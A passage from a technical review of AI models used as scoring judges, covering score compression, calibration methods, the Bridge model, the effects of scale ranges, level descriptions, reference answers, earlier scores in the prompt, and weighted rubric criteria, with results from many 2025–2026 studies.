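This test accounts for errors in the first rater's scores, but a judge can still appear compressed when its scores are as spread out as the human ones. Suppose everyone's spread is equal, the two raters correlate at 0.70, and the judge correlates with the first rater at 0.55. The judge's slope on the first rater's scores is then 0.55 and the second rater's is 0.70, so the judge appears to compress by 0.15. The effect reversed in the set where the best judge correlated with a rater more closely than the other rater did (0.69 vs. 0.62), which may be relevant.

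Comparing a judge's slope with a human rater's is still much better than comparing it with 1. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one human rater's slope against the other ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 across traits, while the judges' slopes ranged from 0.14 to 0.54. In that study, a slope of 0.14 would have been cause for concern but 0.5 would not.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

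Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score such drawings from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They used 597 drawings, about 100 for each score people had given, and compared the judges with image models trained on human-scored drawings.

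GPT-5 was within a point of the human score 92% of the time, about as often as the best trained model (91%). But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern central tendency, and found it in every language model they tested.

Part of this pattern is inevitable, because a judge can't score a drawing below 0 or above 5, so every error at either end of the scale goes toward the middle. Zhang and colleagues report that 34.0% of GPT-5's scores were errors toward the center, compared with 25.6% for the trained model, but a judge that made more errors of every kind would also have a higher figure. They also show that GPT-5's average scores rise too slowly as the human scores rise, which regression to the mean would cause in any imperfect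 judge. It is fairer to compare this slope with the trained model's, and GPT-5's was only 0.049 lower (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096).

The counts of each score are better evidence. Among the drawings that people scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 gave 48 fives and people gave 100. Among those they scored 0 or 1, GPT-5 gave 36 zeros and people gave 97. So GPT-5 did underuse both ends of the scale, though apparently for different reasons.

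At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings that deserved one and to only two of the 100 that deserved a 1. It could distinguish the two groups, but its standard for a 0 was too strict. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people scored 5 and to 26 of those that people scored 4. It probably could not tell a 4 from a 5, because a judge that was merely reluctant to give 5s would still give more of them to the better drawings. Zhang and colleagues disagree, arguing that the model was clearly willing to give 5s and that the pattern therefore shows a scoring habit instead of a perceptual limitation.

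Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Adding 30 scored drawings, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on the 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, cut accuracy on the 5s to 5%.

This benchmark includes every zero from a test set of roughly 12,700 drawings, so zeros are much more common in it than in ordinary use. In a clinic, errors on them would barely change the average error, even though finding the patients who score zero matters most in screening.

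### Narrow spread and poor agreement are separate problems

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of judges' scores on answers in Indian languages. The ratios below compare a judge's standard deviation with one human rater's, except for the health questions, where the human ratings are pooled.

| What the judges scored | Spread ratio | Judge–human correlation | Human–human correlation |
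|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Hallucinations | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Health questions, average of four rubrics | 0.44 | 0.09 | – |

The judges compressed the scale on every rubric. But in the first three rows, which cover the same judges and answers, they compressed it most on task quality, where they also agreed most with people. So a narrow spread is a poor guide to how well a judge ranks responses.

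Widening the spread doesn't necessarily improve the ranking much either. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human ratings of other health questions. The average spread ratio rose from 0.32 to 1.07, so the judges' scores varied about as much as people's, but their correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

Tiwari's small local judges, which correlated weakly with people, were also too lenient. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3 8B averaged 23.0 points above the human scores and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 9.5 points above. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a very weak model, so the human scores were probably low and left the judges more room to score too high than too low. Both judges scored the same answers, so this can't explain the 13.5-point difference between them.

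Subtracting 23 points from Llama's scores would remove their average error but wouldn't help with mathematics, where their correlation with people's scores was 0.03, so they contained almost no information about which answers were better.

### What calibration can and can't change

Calibration converts a judge's scores to the human scale using a set of responses that people have also scored. The simplest version adds the same offset to every score, usually the average difference between the human and judge scores. A straight line also stretches or shrinks the scale:

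$$j' = a + b\,j$$

A monotone curve can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, as long as a higher raw score never gets a lower converted score. One example is equipercentile matching. If 30% of the judge's scores are below 600 and 30% of the human scores are below 680, a 600 from the judge becomes a 680.

As noted earlier, Pearson ignores shifts and stretches, so a straight line with b > 0 can't change it. The proof is short. The new mean is a plus b times the old mean, so each response's distance from the mean is multiplied by b:

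$$r' = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)\,b\,(j_i-\bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\;b^2\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)^2}} = r$$

The b in the numerator cancels the √b² in the denominator.

A strictly rising curve can't change Spearman or tau-b either, because it preserves the order of the scores and any ties.

Correcting scores with a curve can change their Pearson correlation with human scores, though perhaps not by much. When Mukherjee and colleagues reshaped each judge's scores to match the human distribution, the effect on task quality was equivalent to a change of about 0.002 in the correlation.

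Calibration can therefore make a pass mark fairer and reduce the average error, but it can't help a judge choose the best of several answers. The proofs assume that one rule applies to all the scores and that the results aren't rounded or capped. Using a different line for each rubric and then pooling the scores can raise or lower the correlation.

### How many human-scored examples it takes

Sunkavalli tested calibration on Portuguese essays that had played no part in fitting it. The errors below are root mean squared errors, averaged across the judges:

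| Calibration | Human-scored essays | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile curve | 100 | 178 |

Thirty essays were enough to get nearly all the benefit of an offset, as a simple calculation shows. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of σ once the offset is removed, an offset estimated from n essays leaves a typical error of σ√(1 + 1/n). With σ = 159.5, this gives 167, 162 and 160 for 10, 30 and 100 essays, matching the table. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which an offset can't correct however many essays are used to estimate it.

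The uncalibrated judges had larger errors than if every essay had simply been given the average human score. That would produce an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores.

Sunkavalli attributes the curve's poor result to overfitting, meaning that it followed chance features of the 100 essays. The weak correlation is probably a better explanation. The straight line with the smallest error has a slope of r × s_h/s_j and leaves an error of

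$$s_h\sqrt{1-r^2} \approx 180 \times 0.854 \approx 154$$

A conversion that gives the judge the same mean and spread as people leaves

$$s_h\sqrt{2(1-r)} \approx 180 \times 0.98 \approx 176$$

These are very close to the reported errors for the line and the curve, so the curve would have done badly even with unlimited examples.

A user therefore often has to choose between matching the spread of human scores and minimizing error. The line with the smallest error gives scores with a standard deviation of r × s_h, or about half the human spread when r is 0.52. Its scores are compressed because the judge isn't reliable enough to justify extreme ones. A school should match the human spread if it wants the right number of top grades, or use the line with the smallest error if it wants each student's score to be as close as possible to the one a person would give.

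Calibrating Nova Lite with an offset estimated from 100 essays cut the share of all essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. But it also raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

With a weaker judge, a small set of examples can do harm. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a separate straight line for each of the four health rubrics and then calculated one correlation over all the scores:

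| Judge | No rescaling | 10 examples | 40 examples | 80 examples | 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.154 | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.150 |

This doesn't contradict the proof, because four different lines were fitted. When the true correlation is about 0.13, a least-squares line fitted to ten examples will slope downward about a third of the time, which reverses the judge's ranking on that rubric. A plain offset can't reverse the ranking, and is probably safer when there are few examples or the judge is weak.

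Researchers can instead put human-scored examples in the judge's prompt, which can change its judgments as well as its scale. Adding up to three examples per prompt raised the untrained Sarvam-M's correlation from 0.106 to 0.184, more than rescaling achieved with the trained version. But *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a more elaborate form of calibration, found that GPT-4o-mini improved only slightly when given examples.

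### The Bridge model

Maia Polo and colleagues' method, called Bridge, treats a score as the visible result of an underlying quality that varies continuously. The judge's version of that quality is a distorted copy of the human one:

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\,Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top}X$$

X is a list of features of the response, such as its length, and γ gives the effect of each feature on the judge beyond its effect on people. Cut-offs turn the underlying quality into scores:

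$$P(\text{human score} > k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Z_{\text{human}}-\alpha_k)}}$$

The judge has its own cut-offs, which can be unevenly spaced, like the steps in the Rasch model described earlier. Fitting Bridge takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible score, either from the model's output probabilities or by running it many times (50 in these experiments).
2. Convert those probabilities into a single value of Z_judge for each response.
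3. Use a small set of human scores to estimate β, γ and the human cut-offs.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges and between 20 and 320 human labels. They used 2,780 scored responses from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Even with no features in X, Bridge on average matched human verdicts more often than the raw judges did, and it gave more accurate probabilities for those verdicts.

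Without features and with a positive β, Bridge can't reorder responses by their underlying quality, just as a rising curve can't. But Z_judge contains more information than a whole-number score. If a judge would give one response a 4 nearly every time and another a 4 or a 5 about equally often, a single run may score both as 4, but Z_judge is higher for the second.

Adding features can change the order of the responses, because two responses with the same Z_judge can get different corrections. Length showed the clearest pattern. All six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did, after allowing for quality as people saw it. This conflicts with the common view that AI judges favor long answers, though a judge could favor them and still do so less than people do. The model doesn't show whether the judges undervalued useful detail or people overvalued padding, and Maia Polo and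 colleagues caution that these are associations, not causal effects. Most of the improvement in prediction came without any features.

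## What fixes the meaning of a score: scales, level descriptions and reference answers

Calibration gives a judge's scores a meaning after the judge has produced them. The judge's instructions can do this beforehand with scale anchors, the parts of the instructions that fix what a score means. One anchor is the range, since a 4 out of 5 is better than a 4 out of 10. Another is a level description, such as "answers both, with a minor gap" for a 4 in the leap-year example. A third is a sample answer with a known score, usually a reference answer worth a 5.

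Anchoring bias, which is different from the use of scale anchors, is the tendency for a number someone has already seen to pull their later estimate toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the UN. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question, whereas a scale anchor gives a judge information about the scale.

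### Three scales, 12 people and six models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment separates the effect of the range from that of the number of values available. Most of the instructions listed qualities to consider but didn't describe any score, so raters had little besides the range to indicate what a score meant.

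For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores and the models' scores, then calculated the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two averages:

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
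| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale did worst overall but best on MT-Bench.

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. The approximation used earlier for Pearson correlations gives an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89 for the overall 0–5 result. The MT-Bench intervals are far wider because there are only 25 items, at about 0.15 to 0.76 for 0–5 and 0.23 to 0.79 for 0–10. Comparisons between scales are more precise than these intervals suggest, because the same items were scored on all three scales. Resampling the items would show how much more precise. Even so, 25 items are very unlikely to be enough to determine which scale is best for MT-Bench.

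A single judge's results can be noisy across repeat runs. Li and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Both models agreed better with people on the 0–5 scale than on the 0–10 scale at all four temperatures, which supports the overall result. But Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at one temperature and 0.784 at the next. That difference of 0.080 is larger than the overall difference of 0.048 between the best and worst scales.

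The students' own scoring may also partly explain the poor result on 0–10. They gave new scores on each scale, so the human reference changed along with the judges' scores. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while among the six women it hardly changed (0.933 and 0.932). The models' agreement with the men also fell more (0.839 to 0.751) than their agreement with the women (0.831 to 0.805). In groups this small, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale unusually could produce much of this pattern.

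So 0–5 is a sensible default, but the evidence that it makes judges better is weak.

### Small errors with low agreement

On MT-Bench, with the 0–5 scale, the models' average score typically differed from the students' by 8.5% of the range, or about 0.4 points. This error was smaller than on sentence similarity (10.2%), but the ICC was also lower, at 0.517 compared with 0.905.

This is the restriction of range described earlier: the errors are small, but so are the differences between items. For a large sample,

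$$1-\text{ICC} \approx \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{s_h^2+s_j^2+(\bar h-\bar j)^2}$$

where the bars and the s terms are the human and judge means and standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, their root mean square is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. Assuming also that people and judges have the same mean and spread, the formula implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for the MT-Bench answers and 1.5 points for the sentence pairs. An error of 0.4 points is small compared with 1.5 but not compared with 0.5.

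The judges therefore gave most MT-Bench answers roughly the right score but were poor at telling them apart.

### Thirteen ranges for the same judgment

A stricter test keeps the judge, the response and the instructions the same and changes only the range. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, a different team from the one behind Prometheus, did this with 13 ranges. Some were ordinary, such as 0–10 and 0–100, and others were deliberately strange, such as 0.74–1.48. GPT-5-mini wrote responses to 2,284 benchmark questions and then scored them, giving only a number. The researchers converted every score to a common scale:

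$$S' = 100 \times \frac{S-\min}{\max-\min}$$

Across the other 12 ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from the same response's score on 0–5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. In the published counts, the share that moved by more than 10 points was about 10% on the 0–10 and 0–100 scales, 16% on 0–1, and 24% on 0.74–1.48. Rounding can't explain the changes on 0–10 and 0–100, because rounding to the nearest whole number on a 0–5 scale moves a score by at most 10 points. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run on the 0–5 scale would measure.

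Scores moved more on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks with checkable answers (19.9% vs. 11.8%), but not every benchmark fit this pattern. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, had a rate of 9.9%, below the 14.6% for AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini's Arena-Hard scores averaged the equivalent of 97.4 out of 100, so nearly all were already at the top.

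A second experiment, which used 0–100 as the baseline, shows why odd boundaries cause trouble. With a range of 6.2–7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points. The judge gave 7.0 most often, 58.5% of the time, and that converts to 100 × (7.0 − 6.2)/1.0 = 80 on the common scale. On the 0–5 scale, its most common score was 5.0, which converts to 100. The judge may have rated the responses equally highly in both cases but used a round number instead of the true maximum. With a range of 1.3–2.04, only 12.1% of scores moved that far, because 2.0 is close to the maximum and converts to 95. According to *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, number preferences like those Asato and colleagues estimated could produce this behavior.

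Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one brought scores on the 6.2–7.2 range closer to those on the 0–5 range. The share of mathematics scores that differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "fully correct" is harder to apply to an open-ended answer. Listing the permitted scores helped less, reducing the share to 25.4% for mathematics and 93.7% for Arena-Hard.

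Stronger judges' scores generally changed less when the scoring range changed. On two benchmarks, switching from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Changing the range also affected all the models under test similarly. When Kim and colleagues had judges score responses from eight models on six ranges, the average Arena-Hard score fell by up to 9.8 points, but the models' order never changed. The range therefore matters more for setting a pass mark or comparing scores from two studies than for ranking models within one study.

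This study measures stability and includes no human scores. Changing the scoring range could move a judge's scores closer to the ones people give.

### Shifted five-point scales compared with human scores

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did use human scores. He had small models rate news summaries on four five-point scales: 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Correlations ignore such shifts, so a judge that treated these as the same scale would agree with people equally well on all four. The Spearman correlations for coherence show that the judges did not:

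| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The 95% margins of error are at most about 0.06, so chance can't explain the largest differences. No score range was best for every judge. On the 2–6 scale, Llama gave far too many 4s and Qwen2.5 7B gave too many 2s. When a judge gives the same score too often, its scores distinguish between fewer summaries.

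Fujinuma found that smaller models from the same family had similar habits and used one to cancel the other's. The method, contrastive decoding, subtracts part of the small model's preference for each score from the main model's:

$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

The weight λ controls how much to subtract. Subtracting raised Qwen2.5 14B's average correlation for coherence over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438, but it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average for relevance from 0.371 to 0.299, so it wasn't a dependable fix.

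On BiGGen Bench, the scoring range made almost no difference: Llama's correlations ran from 0.336 to 0.361 and Qwen2.5 14B's from 0.489 to 0.517. BiGGen Bench describes each score, while the instructions for the summaries defined the quality being scored but not what each score meant. If the judges saw those descriptions, they may have relied on them rather than on habits about numbers. The largest model in this study had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current leading models, which were steadier in the 13-range study.

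### Whether level descriptions help

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) removed parts of the judge's prompt on BiGGen Bench and compared the resulting scores with people's. The full prompt included a reference answer worth a 5 and criteria that stated the quality to assess and described each score.

| The judge sees | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
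| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria and the reference answer both help, and each matters more when the other is missing. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people by 0.075 when it still had the reference answer and by 0.151 when it didn't. Without either, GPT-4o remained almost as consistent from run to run (a Krippendorff's α of 0.896 instead of 0.908), so a user who checked only consistency would have missed the large drop in agreement.

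These correlations use the average of five runs, which can separate responses that a single run would score the same. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 for a single run without random variation, 0.648 for the median of five runs and 0.666 for their average.

Yamauchi and colleagues then kept the statement of the quality being scored and removed only some of the level descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 did about as well as describing all five, and had the highest correlation of the versions they tried. They suggest reconsidering whether the three middle descriptions are needed.

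An earlier study also found small benefits from detail. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, published in 2025, used eight datasets with human scores for 34 criteria and gave judges no reference answers. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, another added the criterion's name, and a third added its definition and a description of each score. The Pearson correlations with people were:

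| Judge | Quality in general | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion provided all the benefit. The two smallest models gained more from the full rubric, while Phi-3 got worse. On a set of stories with unusual criteria, the average correlation rose from 0.273 with the name alone to 0.340 with the full rubric, but on news summaries it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376. A full rubric probably helps less with a criterion like "fluency", whose meaning the model has already learned, than with one that people could interpret in several ways.

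Murugadoss and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model and requires no scoring instructions. For fluency, it correlated with human scores at 0.430, compared with 0.312 for scores based on the full rubric. A judge's fluency score may therefore partly reflect how closely a text resembles the judge's training data instead of how well the text meets the description. The models tested are old, and newer ones may follow rubrics more closely.

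Middle descriptions may still be useful despite these two studies, because both measure correlation, which largely ignores where a judge draws the line between one score and the next. The teacher and the judge in the leap-year example disagreed about whether the missing exception was "a minor gap" (the description of a 4) or "an error that the reader would take away" (the description of a 3). A rubric that described only a 1 and a 5 would not help them resolve this. Someone who sets a pass mark of 4 should describe the 3 and the 4 carefully, then check how often the judge and people give exactly the same score to responses near the pass mark.

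The order of the descriptions can also affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question with the scores as options. It reports that six judges on four datasets had statistically significant preferences for options in certain positions, and that these preferences differed from model to model. It detects these preferences by scoring each response several times, rearranging the descriptions so that every score appears equally often in every position. When a prompt contained several criteria, their order also had a significant effect.

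### How much a reference answer contributes

In the Prometheus ablations, removing the reference answer hurt the judge's performance more than removing the rubric. On BiGGen Bench, however, Yamauchi and colleagues found that removing the criteria hurt performance more than removing the reference answer.

Lin (2026) argues strongly for reference answers in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. The questions came from Taiwanese national exams. Two inexpensive models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, served as six judges and scored answers to 12 of the questions under three conditions. The paper uses "rubric" to mean both the scoring criteria and the official answer.

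| The judge sees | ICC among the six judges |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing both the criteria and the official answer also raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. A mathematics question and a civics question kept their full spread of scores, probably because the judges could work out the answers themselves. On questions that judges could check only against the official answer, the spread shrank to about a third of its original size.

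But Lin measured how well the AI judges agreed with one another and, as he acknowledges, no human marker scored the answers. He did check the ends of the scale. The judges gave a blank answer zero all 432 times and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. These checks rule out gross errors, but they don't show whether the judges would give partial credit where a teacher would. If removing the criteria made all six judges more generous about the same mistake, their agreement with one another would stay high while their agreement with teachers fell.

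The finding about criteria also rests on few questions. Three of the 12 had no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to score those responses against. Only five of the 12 separated the answers well. The essays got nearly the same score whoever wrote them, even with a 26-level rubric, and without human scores it's unclear whether the essays were equally good or the judges missed the differences.

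The studies probably conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks differ. An exam question in geography or chemistry often has one right answer, and the official solution contains most of what a marker needs to know. BiGGen Bench tasks are open-ended, so a reference shows only one of many good answers, while the hand-written criteria describe what to look for in the others. A scale anchor should help most when it gives the judge information it doesn't already have and can't work out.

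A reference answer usually shows only what a top score looks like. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a way to produce examples for the lower scores. BiGGen Bench and FLASK supply only reference answers worth a 5, so a model writes answers meant to earn scores from 1 to 4, and a review step checks them. The purpose was to test whether the score attached to a reference answer distorts the judge's own scores, which would be a form of anchoring bias.

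### When the judge sees a previous score

A judge can see an earlier score in ordinary use. In many systems, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the model revises the draft until the score is high enough. The old score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the revision.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with 20 texts of moderate to good quality, eight judges and a scale of 0–5 on which a 4 was a pass. There were three conditions:

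- The judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric.
- The judge also saw a note that the text was a revision.
- The judge saw the note, the number of the attempt and a previous score.

The texts were the same in all three conditions. The previous scores were random numbers below 4, but the judges weren't told this. Each judge scored each text 100 times in every condition at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 attempts in total. The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by the typical standard deviation of the scores.

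| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
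| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the change was tiny for two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest change in points but only a moderate d, because its scores varied more to begin with. The effect was weakest for code review, with an average change of −0.05, and strongest for factual questions, at −0.34.

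It isn't clear that the number itself caused the drop. Besides adding the score, the third condition added an attempt number and changed the layout used in the second. If the number were pulling scores toward itself, a previous score of 1.0 should also lower the new score more than a 3.9 would. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision note and to 4.36 with a previous score, but the average was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like an effect of being told that an earlier attempt had failed. But for one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score, as anchoring would predict. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest testing a prompt that contains an irrelevant number in place of the score. Testing previous scores above the pass mark would also help, since the experiment can't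 show whether a high number pulls scores up.

Changing the instructions didn't reduce the drop for that summary. The total drop was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 when the judge had to analyze each criterion first. The warning stopped higher previous scores from producing higher new ones, but the judge still marked the text down whenever it saw a previous score.

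Another test shows that earlier verdicts can reduce agreement with people. GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three compliance categories, with human labels as the correct answers. On messages that another classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 chose the correct category 21.6% of the time without seeing the wrong label, but only 11.3% of the time when the label was shown. On messages that the other classifier had labeled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning did help here. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was shown. Since the warning worked on one task but failed on another, it is safer to keep earlier scores of the same response out of the judge's prompt.

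## Rubrics made of separate criteria

Level descriptions and reference answers help a judge choose a single number, but the judge still has to weigh a response's strengths against its faults. A list of yes/no criteria, like the one for the leap-year answer, splits this task into smaller verdicts that a formula adds up. According to Chen and colleagues, HealthBench, a test of chatbots' medical advice, uses 48,562 such criteria written by physicians.

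### The weighted sum

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that taking both can cause serious bleeding | 6 | met | unmet |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 2 | unmet | met |
| Suggests another painkiller to ask about | 1 | unmet | met |
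| Uses plain language | 1 | met | met |

The score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. Response A scores 7/10 = 0.70 and response B scores 4/10 = 0.40. With equal weights, A would score 0.50 and B 0.75, so B would rank higher despite lacking the warning.

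As with the leap-year list, the rubric's author decides how much an omission matters, and must also anticipate everything that could make an answer good or bad. The judge must still decide whether a response meets each criterion, such as whether "ibuprofen can upset your stomach" counts as a warning about bleeding, so it can be lenient on individual criteria.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with equal weights. First, a response that names the wrong capital of France can beat a correct one by including a heading and a friendly closing. Second, if three criteria describe the same recommendation in different words, a response gets credit for it three times. Yang, Pan and colleagues instead have a model compare the importance of the criteria two at a time, and they calculate the weights from those comparisons. On six benchmarks, these weights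 picked the preferred response more often than equal weights did.

However, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed the weights and the way of combining them, and found no consistent improvement. Both results are plausible. If good responses meet most criteria and bad ones meet few, almost any weights will put them in the same order. Weights matter for responses like B, which fail the essential criterion but meet the rest.

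*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking for this problem by calculating the largest share of full marks that a response can keep if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. If the bleeding warning is the only essential criterion, that share is 40% with the weights above and 75% with equal weights.

The number of criteria can also change how strict a judge is. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had a judge check whether answers were faithful to their source passages, using either its own unguided judgment or a list of generic checks:

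| Checks | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Ten checks caught 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful answers but rejected most of the faithful ones. The checks failed answers that combined facts from several passages, which the human annotators had accepted. Even good checks can reject many good answers when a response must pass all of them. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good answers pass. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that conservative ways of combining criteria and more complex rubrics tended to lower agreement between judges and people. Representative examples and added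 context raised it.

### Agreement on single criteria

Two studies from 2026 compared judges' verdicts on single criteria with people's:

| Study | Material | Items | Human raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | Mathematics solutions | 664 | 2 of the authors | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Financial reports | 4,052 | 3 analysts | 84.8% | 0.694 |

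*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the judge. The paper's rubrics list steps that a solution should contain, mistakes that lose points and clever approaches that earn a bonus. The judge's high agreement with people may be partly because those people were two of the authors, who know what the rubrics are supposed to mean better than an outside teacher would.

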